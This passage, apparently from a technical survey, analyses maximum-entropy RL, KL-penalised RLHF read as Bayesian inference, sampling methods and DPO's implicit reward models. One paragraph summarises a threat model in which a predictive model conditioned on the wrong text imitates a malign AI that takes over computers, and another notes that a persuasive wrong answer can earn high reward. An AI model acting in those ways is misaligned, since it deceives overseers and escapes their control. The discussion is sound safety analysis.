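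They also prove that adding such traps to a problem with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as possible without changing the ordinary best policy. The proof concerns fully trained policies, so more data would not help. A smaller entropy weight can help. At a weight of 0.1, the good state in the example is worth about 0.84 and the bad one about −0.93.

The argument implies that SAC should struggle where success depends on precise actions at critical moments. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that it did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a realistic quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one that requires getting round a wall. Practitioners already knew that SAC can lose to PPO on such control problems, so with this comparison alone, the argument is partly explaining a known result rather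 than predicting a new one. Stronger evidence comes from training a second critic without entropy and switching to it wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This largely corrected SAC's behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor, as expected if entropy caused the failures.

### Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

A policy that has learned many ways to do a task should cope better when one of them stops working. Researchers had often observed this with maximum-entropy RL, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) supplied proofs.

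Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards, within limits, to do as much damage as possible. Their theorem for rewards equates the policy's average reward after the worst permitted change with its maximum-entropy objective. That worst change turns r into r − log π, so that actions the policy takes often lose value relative to those it takes rarely. In the choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the 73% policy ends up with 2.31 and a policy that always takes the better action ends up with 2. (The change can raise rewards because of where the theorem sets its baseline. Only the comparison matters.)

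Eysenbach and Levine tested this on four simulated control tasks. They scored each policy by the reward minus the log-probability of the action it took (r − log π), and only maximum-entropy RL did well. But the average of this score is expected reward plus entropy, which is what maximum-entropy RL trains a policy to maximise. Only a failure of training could have produced a different result, so the test was not severe.

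Their theorem for dynamics is more informative. It guarantees a minimum performance when an adversary alters how the world responds to actions, and the range of alterations it covers is at least as large as the policy's entropy. A larger entropy weight should therefore protect against larger disturbances. However, the guarantee for a given reward requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward. This is roughly the logarithm of the original plus a bonus for transitions with unpredictable outcomes, and the bonus is hard to compute without a model of the environment.

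Several experiments on dynamics could have gone the other way:

- A simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then moved the puck in the middle of the episode. Only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger shifts, as the theorem suggests.
- In a peg-insertion task, a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy RL both coped with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 cm only maximum-entropy RL still succeeded, and beyond that both failed.
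- In a navigation task with a new obstacle, the ordinary policy always hit it. Adding random noise to that policy could get it past the obstacle, but only by sending it through costly areas. The maximum-entropy policy often avoided both, because it had learned to be precise near the costly areas and varied elsewhere.

The comparison with added noise makes the navigation test a fairly severe one.

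Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested robustness to a different disturbance, noise in the agent's observations. They trained PPO controllers for two chaotic systems, with ten models at each of five entropy settings. On the Lorenz system, robustness increased with entropy across the whole range. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it increased up to an intermediate setting and then fell. The second result shows that more entropy does not always bring more robustness, but it does not refute Eysenbach and Levine, whose theorems do not cover noisy observations.

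The entropy weight fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so every model finished on the same objective. A theorem about the optimum of the entropy objective therefore cannot explain why the models still differed. The early entropy must have led training to different solutions, and Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust networks tended to have smaller weights.

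An earlier theorem about robustness is an example of relabelling. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy RL produces the policy with the best worst-case performance. The proof takes that policy, π_robust, and defines the reward as log π_robust. Writing down this reward therefore requires already knowing the robust policy, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

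### Uncertainty about the environment

Levine lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the attractions of control as inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that this strategy is poor because the framework ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

Their counterexample has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and a single try reveals which. Every other action gives 0.999. With more than a few rounds, the best plan is to try action 2 first, then keep taking it if it gives +2 or switch to action 1 for good if it gives −2. The average reward lost by not knowing the answer in advance, called the *regret*, is then 1.5.

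Soft Q-learning uses the average reward of action 2, which is 0, and so ranks it as the worst action. With N = 100 and β = 1, it tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the policy greedier, and it then tries action 2 only about once in two million rounds. Even with the best β, regret grows in proportion to N.

Averaging wrongly treats an unknown but fixed fact as a new coin toss each round. Avoiding action 2 would be right if its reward did depend on such a toss, but the fact never changes, so one bad reward gives the agent information it can use for the rest of the game.

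*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, takes this into account. Before each episode, the agent draws a possible environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. In the counterexample, it tries action 2 half the time until it learns which environment it is in, and its regret is 2.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also repair the inference framework itself, with an algorithm called *K-learning*. It scores an action by

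β log E[exp(Q*/β)],

where Q* is the true best value of the action and E averages over the agent's beliefs about the environment. This is the same kind of formula that made exact inference reckless about coin tosses. Optimism about pure chance is a mistake, but optimism about a fact that the agent can find out leads it to look. At β = 0.1, action 2 now scores 1.93, and with N = 100 the agent tries it 99% of the time. For larger problems, K-learning approximates the score by adding a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action, and it follows a schedule for β. Its regret is at most about 2.2 in the counterexample, and in general it has nearly the same guarantee as Thompson sampling.

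A harder test, DeepSea, is an N × N grid where the agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. Random moves reach it about once in 2^N episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. This was true whether the values were stored in tables or estimated by small neural networks.

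These results count against the claim that entropy gives good exploration in general. They don't show that SAC or MPO is a bad algorithm, and O'Donoghue and colleagues say such methods can do extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck. Their paper left open whether K-learning keeps its advantage in large problems.

### Active inference

Active inference, which Karl Friston and others developed as a theory of both brains and machines, is a rival unification with information-seeking built in. An agent has a probability distribution over the outcomes it prefers and chooses actions that minimise *expected free energy*. This is the sum of risk, which is the KL divergence from predicted to preferred outcomes, and ambiguity, which is how uninformative the agent expects its observations to be. Because of the ambiguity term, active inference predicts that an agent will give up some reward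 for a clearer view of its situation, even with no further decision to make. Control as inference, in Levine's form, does not predict this. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when active inference agents also maximise reward. If the preferred distribution contains only the highest-reward outcomes, the standard version can choose the best action when planning one step ahead, but not further, because it compares fixed sequences of actions and the best plan may depend on what happens along the way. A newer, recursive version can find the best action over any finite number of steps. They also cite several studies in which active inference matched or beat RL, with the clearest gains in environments that keep changing. However, the preferred distribution can be adjusted as freely as the prior in a Bayesian model of the mind.

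## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that RLHF is better described as revising a belief than as a control problem in which a policy earns a reward and is penalised for drifting from a reference model. The reference model π_ref is the prior, and the reward is the evidence, with exp(r/β) as its likelihood. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by Z gives the posterior, which is π*, the optimum of the penalised objective. The derivation uses Levine's optimality variable, with a pretrained language model as the prior instead of uniformly random actions.

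In the example with answers A, B and C, subtracting 2 from every reward turns the likelihoods into probabilities without changing π*. At β = 1:

| Answer | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

If a judge approves A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always, the posterior is the probability of each answer given that the reference model wrote it and the judge approved it. One can sample from π* without any training by drawing answers from the reference model until the judge approves one. This takes 3.4 draws on average here, but it could take millions for a language model whose good answers are rare.

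Under the Bayesian interpretation, β sets how strongly a reward counts as evidence. Halving β has the same effect as adding approval from a second, independent judge with the same standards, and changes the posterior to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what β should be, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little help in choosing such settings.

RL approximates the posterior π* by variational inference. The rearranged objective implies that any update that raises the penalised objective reduces KL(π‖π*) by the same amount divided by β. This is true throughout training, even if the policy never reaches π*.

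### Collapse, the penalty and early stopping

Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives only the top-scoring answer, or some mixture of the top answers if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that a perfect reward and perfect exploration would not prevent it, and that we would not want a model to write only one text even if that text were the best. Collapse also destroys the model's information about its own uncertainty.

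Researchers had already seen RL make text repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarisation and story generation, so collapse was not a new prediction. Korbak and colleagues use it to argue that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence. RL without divergence minimisation degenerates, while non-RL methods that minimise a divergence work well. They conclude that calling the method RL is "just a redescription".

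The first half of that argument assumes that training continues to the optimum. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens before training reaches it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its true score, measured by the large model, rose and then fell.

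Adding an explicit KL penalty made the true score level off sooner. But at any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty improved it no more than stopping early would have. The penalty did raise the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence, which fits the theory, because no policy with the same divergence has a higher average reward than π*.

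Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also implicitly penalises moving far from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift even when the explicit penalty is off. They measured only scores, so they did not test whether the penalty preserves diversity. Their result does count against the idea that RLHF needs an explicit penalty to get good scores.

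Later practice supports the same conclusion. Lambert reports that many systems for RL on checkable answers have dropped the penalty. Collapse is also less of a threat there, because every correct answer has the same reward. Suppose A and B are correct and C is wrong. Without a penalty, any mixture of A and B is optimal, including always giving A, and the objective alone doesn't determine which mixture training will reach. With a very small penalty, the only optimum keeps the reference model's 2-to-1 ratio of A to B. The penalty then determines how the policy divides its probability among correct answers, but has almost no effect on how often it is correct.

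Korbak and colleagues name one regularity that their view left unexplained. Bai and colleagues had found in 2022 that, during RLHF, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does imply such a law under one extra assumption. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then π* has an average reward higher by s²/β and a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so

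gain in reward = s √(2 × KL).

For answers A, B and C, this gives a gain of 0.52, while the actual gain is 0.56. The formula also gives the slope, which engineers could measure before training.

But it describes a series of optimal policies, one for each β, whereas Bai and colleagues observed policies during training, which can be far from any optimum. Gao and colleagues compared PPO without a penalty to *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9, and PPO needed far more divergence for a similar improvement. Since π* does at least as well as best-of-n at the same divergence, unpenalised PPO was not passing through a series of posteriors as its reward rose.

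### Sampling from the posterior without RL

The Bayesian view separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to sample from it. The target can come from a yes-or-no rule instead of a graded reward. To stop a model swearing, for example, we can multiply the prior by 0 for any text with a swear word and by 1 for the rest. If only A contains a swear word, B and C get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 after renormalizing. Separating the two choices also lets us distinguish failures due to a bad target from failures due to a bad approximation to a good one.

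If the posterior is what matters, any method of sampling from it could replace RL. Discarding rejected answers is the simplest, but it wastes whole answers that were going wrong from the first line. *Sequential Monte Carlo* drops them earlier. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a version with a learned *twist function*, which estimates from an unfinished text how high the likelihood will be, on average, once the model finishes it. The logarithm of an ideal twist function is the soft value V from control as inference. The algorithm works as follows:

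1. Extend each of K unfinished texts by one token.
2. Give each text a weight according to how much the new token changed the twist function's estimate.
3. Draw K texts at random in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. Repeat, and use the true likelihood instead of the estimate at the last token.

Because of the last step, a poor twist function wastes samples but does not change the distribution that the method approaches as K grows.

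Zhao and colleagues also found a way to bound log Z from above and below, which let them measure how far a trained model was from its posterior and so directly test whether training had reached the target. They used small models on three tasks: writing toxic stories (to find rare bad behaviour), writing one-star reviews, and filling in missing text. In each cell, the first number is KL(π‖π*) and the second is KL(π*‖π).

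| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Sampling guided by contrastively trained twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

PPO minimises the first measure and distributional policy gradient minimises the second. PPO did best on the first measure in the toxic story task. In the text infilling task it was beaten on both, so methods with the same target did not get equally close to it. No method came near the posterior on the infilling task.

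*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar algorithm to mathematics. It used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to decide which unfinished solutions to copy. With 64 samples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 59.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 26.8%. Best-of-64 reached 46.6% and the strongest search method 52.8%.

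They argued for sampling because a search for the highest score exploits the reward model's mistakes, while random resampling retains other solutions. The results fit this argument, but a sharper test would make the reward model worse and see whether sampling's advantage grows. They got the best results by scoring each unfinished solution as a whole, rather than multiplying the scores of its steps as in the probabilistic model, so the gain does not depend on following the theory exactly. They did not compare their method with RL.

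Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, starting explicitly from the Bayesian reading of RLHF. Their method is for agents built on models that outsiders can use but not retrain. They train a small separate model to predict future reward, run 15 copies of the agent in parallel, and periodically replace unpromising runs with copies of better ones. On simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.67 with this method and 0.62 with best-of-15. On a crafting game, it scored 0.85 with the method and 0.73 with best-of-15. But GPT-5.1 did worse on the crafting game with the method (0.79) than with best-of-15 (0.89). Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs gave the reward-predicting model too little variety to learn from, so the method discarded some good runs.

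In the science environment, the method scored higher than GRPO with the same 3-billion-parameter model once it used 25 runs. However, the reported score is that of the best run, as measured by the environment's own reward, so part of the advantage comes from having 25 attempts and knowing which succeeded. That advantage is useful where an agent can try a task repeatedly before committing, but it is not evidence that the runs follow the posterior.

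The posterior over whole runs is also not always the optimum of RL. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's randomness as part of the prior, which repeats the coin-toss mistake from control as inference unless the environment is deterministic.

### When a better approximation gives worse answers

The formula for π* can also be used in reverse, to find the reward that leads to a chosen target. If the reward is β(α − 1) log π_ref, the posterior is proportional to π_ref raised to the power α. For α above 1, this *power distribution* favours answers that are already likely under the reference model. With α = 2, answers A, B and C get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, although the reward includes no outside judgment of quality.

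Sampling from the power distribution differs from the usual practice of sampling each token at a low temperature. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.4 and a single possible continuation, while another has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling picks the first word 31% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution picks it 57% of the time, because that word leads to the most likely complete answer.

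*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a Markov chain to sample from a model's distribution raised to the power α. The algorithm repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point onwards and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. With α = 4, and using about nine times the usual number of tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 78.5% with GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%.

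Power sampling's largest win over GRPO was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the comparison was with a poor RL run. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a wider gap with other base models, where power sampling gained 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 and RL stayed roughly 8 to 12 points ahead of it.

A faster version, *Power-SMC* (2026), replaces the Markov chain with sequential Monte Carlo and has similar accuracy. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 texts, the effective number of texts fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. A cruder method, which keeps the four most probable of 16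 texts every 64 tokens and duplicates them, did nearly as well on MATH500 (70.0% against 70.6%, with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B).

Talwar and colleagues then used the reward above to train models towards the power distribution, which got much closer to it than the samplers did. If accuracy came from matching the target, these models should have done best. The results depended on the model:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest scores of any method tested, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
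- Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% it reached with Power-SMC.
- The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so the target itself favours brevity.

For the base model, then, Power-SMC did well partly because it missed its target. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a bad target and a bad approximation helps explain this result. But the experiment also shows that the choice of target and the choice of approximation are hard to separate in practice, since an error in one can hide an error in the other.

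### Training as conditioning

A model can also learn to condition on human preferences during pretraining. A scoring program labels each piece of training text as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text with its label in front. To get good text, users start with the "good" label. By Bayes' rule, the model then samples from

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text).

The method doesn't need RL or any reward at training time beyond the labels. In experiments published in 2023 and included in his thesis, Korbak found that the method gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other ways he tried of pretraining with feedback. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than using it only in fine-tuning.

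The second finding is hard to explain on a strictly Bayesian account. The order of evidence doesn't affect a posterior, so the same labels should lead to the same model whether they come early or late. The difference must come from how networks learn. Korbak's thesis describes alignment as a series of updates, where the posterior from one stage is the prior for the next. This helps organise the stages, but engineers can't work out when to use which feedback from Bayes' rule alone.

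In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and a prompt as an observation it conditions on. RL with a KL penalty is another way to supply an observation. A pure predictor would not take over computers to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They therefore expect the main danger to be conditioning on the wrong thing, such as text that a malign AI would write, and think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from such models.

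They also noted that we can condition only on observations, not on facts. If a camera shows a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have put a picture of it in front of the lens. A high reward is an observation of the same kind, since a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one can both earn it. If the two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference model.

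Korbak's thesis argues that staying close to human text is itself a safety constraint, because we can never be sure that the reward is right. This constraint weakens as β falls, because updating can multiply the odds of one answer against another by up to exp(reward range/β). With rewards from 0 to 2, that is about 7 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, even very unlikely behaviour can become common if it scores well.

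All these conclusions about the posterior hold only if training has converged. Before then, the policy may favour one of two equally rewarded answers for reasons unrelated to the prior, and it need not be the pretrained predictor conditioned on anything. Even a policy that matches π* exactly on its training prompts may differ from it on others, and the match would cover only its outputs, not how it computes them. Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure whether a model trained with RLHF is best understood as a predictor.

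## The language model as its own reward model

DPO comes from using the formula for π* in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy is the best one. Taking logarithms of π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z and rearranging gives

r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we substitute for r in the Bradley–Terry model:

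P(1 beats 2) = σ(β log(π*(y1)/π_ref(y1)) − β log(π*(y2)/π_ref(y2))).

Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and adjust it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log(π(y_chosen)/π_ref(y_chosen)) − β log(π(y_rejected)/π_ref(y_rejected))).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two stored answers.

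In the three-answer example with β = 1, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and π* gives them 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of π* to the reference model are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z, or 0.77. The difference between C and A is still 2, so we can recover it from the two models' probabilities alone.

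Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form loses no generality. Reward functions can be grouped so that those in the same group differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Each group contains exactly one implicit reward, the one for which π_ref exp(r/β) sums to 1 over all responses to each prompt.

### Two claims in one subtitle

The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, makes one claim about training and another about the trained model. The first is that engineers can skip the reward model and still solve the RLHF problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same optimum, so DPO must have come closer to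 it. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and in later comparisons online training often does better than DPO. But DPO became a standard method, and it came directly from the algebra, so this reinterpretation clearly led to a *new method*.

The trained model is also claimed to be a usable reward model. In one sense this is trivially true. A short lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper on biases in reward models, shows that any policy is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, provided it never produces text that the reference model rules out. For example, a model fine-tuned to insult people is optimal for a reward that favours insults. Every language model is "secretly a reward model" in this sense, so the statement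 is only a relabelling unless someone adds that the reward is a good one.

The claim worth testing is that DPO's implicit reward predicts people's choices between new answers about as well as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalise compared with an explicit reward, so later measurements could have supported or contradicted this claim.

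### How well implicit rewards predict choices

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, which is how often a model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. This widely discussed result appears to show that preference training fails at ranking altogether.

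Chen and colleagues point out that ranking accuracy differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, because the implicit reward divides each probability by the reference model's. In the three-answer example, π* fails on ranking accuracy because it makes B more likely than C although C has the higher reward, but its implicit rewards rank C above B. Chen and colleagues think ranking accuracy matters more in practice, since users receive samples from π, not from π/π_ref.

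Chen and colleagues' results do test whether training reaches the optimum. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen answer, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of that answer by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). Using the raters' votes in one dataset, they calculated that an optimal version of Zephyr would have a ranking accuracy of between 90% and 100%, depending on β, whereas the real model's accuracy was 42%. Some of this gap arises because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

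They also trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. By the time the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Their theorem explains why. If the reference model makes the rejected answer e^c times as likely as the chosen one, the model's ranking flips only when the loss falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 50, which is possible for long answers, the loss must drop from 0.69 to 0.007. The implicit reward, by contrast, ranks the pair correctly at any loss below 0.69.

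Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured the implicit reward directly. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new comparisons from that dataset and five others. On the training dataset, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward won more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward trailed by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

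A deficit of that size can matter when the reward is used to label data for further training. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO and ran two more rounds, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to judge its new answers. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the implicit-reward runs used a lower learning rate and twice as many passes over the data.

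Explicit reward models have also scored higher than implicit rewards on more recent benchmarks. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 55.4, while several explicit reward models of similar size averaged between 62 and 70. The models had different training data, so these scores don't establish that the form of the reward caused the gap.

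### Why the same data and loss give different rewards

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models that share the same data, loss and starting model and differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the network's *hidden representation* of the whole answer, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer and compares the total with the reference model's.

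To see the effect of this difference, suppose a prompt has four one-word answers, and a comparison prefers "Yes" to "No". Suppose too that training changes only the network's last layer. A language model gives each word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A DPO update raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount, here 1, and leaves the other two scores alone. With β = 1:

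| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| Certainly | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes" but loses exactly as much reward as "Nope", because both become less probable as "Yes" becomes more probable. The model has learned to prefer one word to another without learning anything about agreement. In an explicit reward model, the same update raises the reward of any answer whose hidden representation is closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", which probably includes "Certainly".

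Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token answers, with the hidden representations fixed. The implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts, while an explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations are well organised. For longer answers, the change in implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Raising the reward for one word tends to lower it for other words that could fill the same place, so a paraphrase of a preferred answer can lose reward.

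This account predicts that implicit rewards will do badly especially on reworded answers. Razin and colleagues first tested it with four small models, using questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Chance is 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rewards for paraphrases in the wrong direction. The mechanism allows this, and a general lack of capability would not explain it.

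They then trained both kinds of reward on realistic data, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
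| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

As predicted, implicit rewards did worse than explicit rewards when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They were also less accurate on new chat data, which fits the account because new answers to familiar kinds of question differ from the old ones mostly in wording. The account also implies that explicit rewards should have no special advantage on unfamiliar subjects, and they had none. It does not explain why implicit rewards trained on chat were ten points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not explain this either. The result qualifies Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards generalise better, because that finding came from test sets that contained mostly chat, questions and summaries.

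A rival explanation was that implicit reward models are harder to train because they must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. A policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as they were under the reference model. For example, if the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the policy can meet this condition while generating one at most about three times in a billion.

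They checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally very hard to find. An implicit reward model with 1 billion parameters distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it generated no valid cycles when used as a language model.

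Two other possible causes of the gap were the implicit model's use of hidden representations from unfinished answers and its comparison with a reference model. To test them, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the representations of all the intermediate tokens, and implicit models without a reference model. Neither difference explained the gap.

The experiments do not contradict the theorem that every reward has an implicit form. The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, while the experiments concern the policy that gradient training finds from limited data. If "secretly a reward model" is taken to mean that the language model will be as accurate as a separate reward model trained on the same data, it is a testable prediction, and the measurements refute it for familiar subjects described in new words.

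### A score for every token

DPO treats an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again at the level of tokens, using the soft Bellman equations from control as inference. The state s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. V(s) is the soft value of the text so far, now with the reference model as the prior. Rearranging the equations gives

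β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The V terms cancel when summed over a whole answer, except for the value of the bare prompt, which equals β log Z. Two answers to the same prompt share that value, so it drops out of the comparison. The loss is therefore the original DPO loss, and training would not change. The derivation does add an interpretation of each token's share of the implicit reward, which should be the token's *advantage*, or how much it improves the answer's prospects.

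Suppose answer A starts with one word, while B and C both start with a different word and differ from each other only in their second word. The opening shared by B and C has probability 0.40 under the reference model and 0.72 under π*, so it scores log(0.72/0.40), about 0.59. It gets this credit because it leads to the two better answers. The second word then adds 0.64 for C and subtracts 0.36 for B, giving totals of 1.23 for C and 0.23 for B, the same implicit rewards as before.

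The training data contained only people's comparisons of complete answers, so sensible scores for single tokens would confirm a novel prediction. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues give a handful of examples as evidence. In one, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. A DPO-trained model's token scores changed mainly at these two errors. The researchers call this a promising sign that needs a large-scale study. The evidence is weak because an expert chose the errors and nobody measured how often the scores miss one.

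The derivation also implies that the most probable answer under π* is the one with the highest reward after the penalty. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried *beam search*, which extends several promising texts in parallel. With five beams, the win rate of the model's summaries against those preferred by human labellers rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the answers became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward. The theory is consistent with both results, but the experiment compared only DPO models trained with different values of β. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain beam search produces without DPO training.

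### Process rewards without step labels

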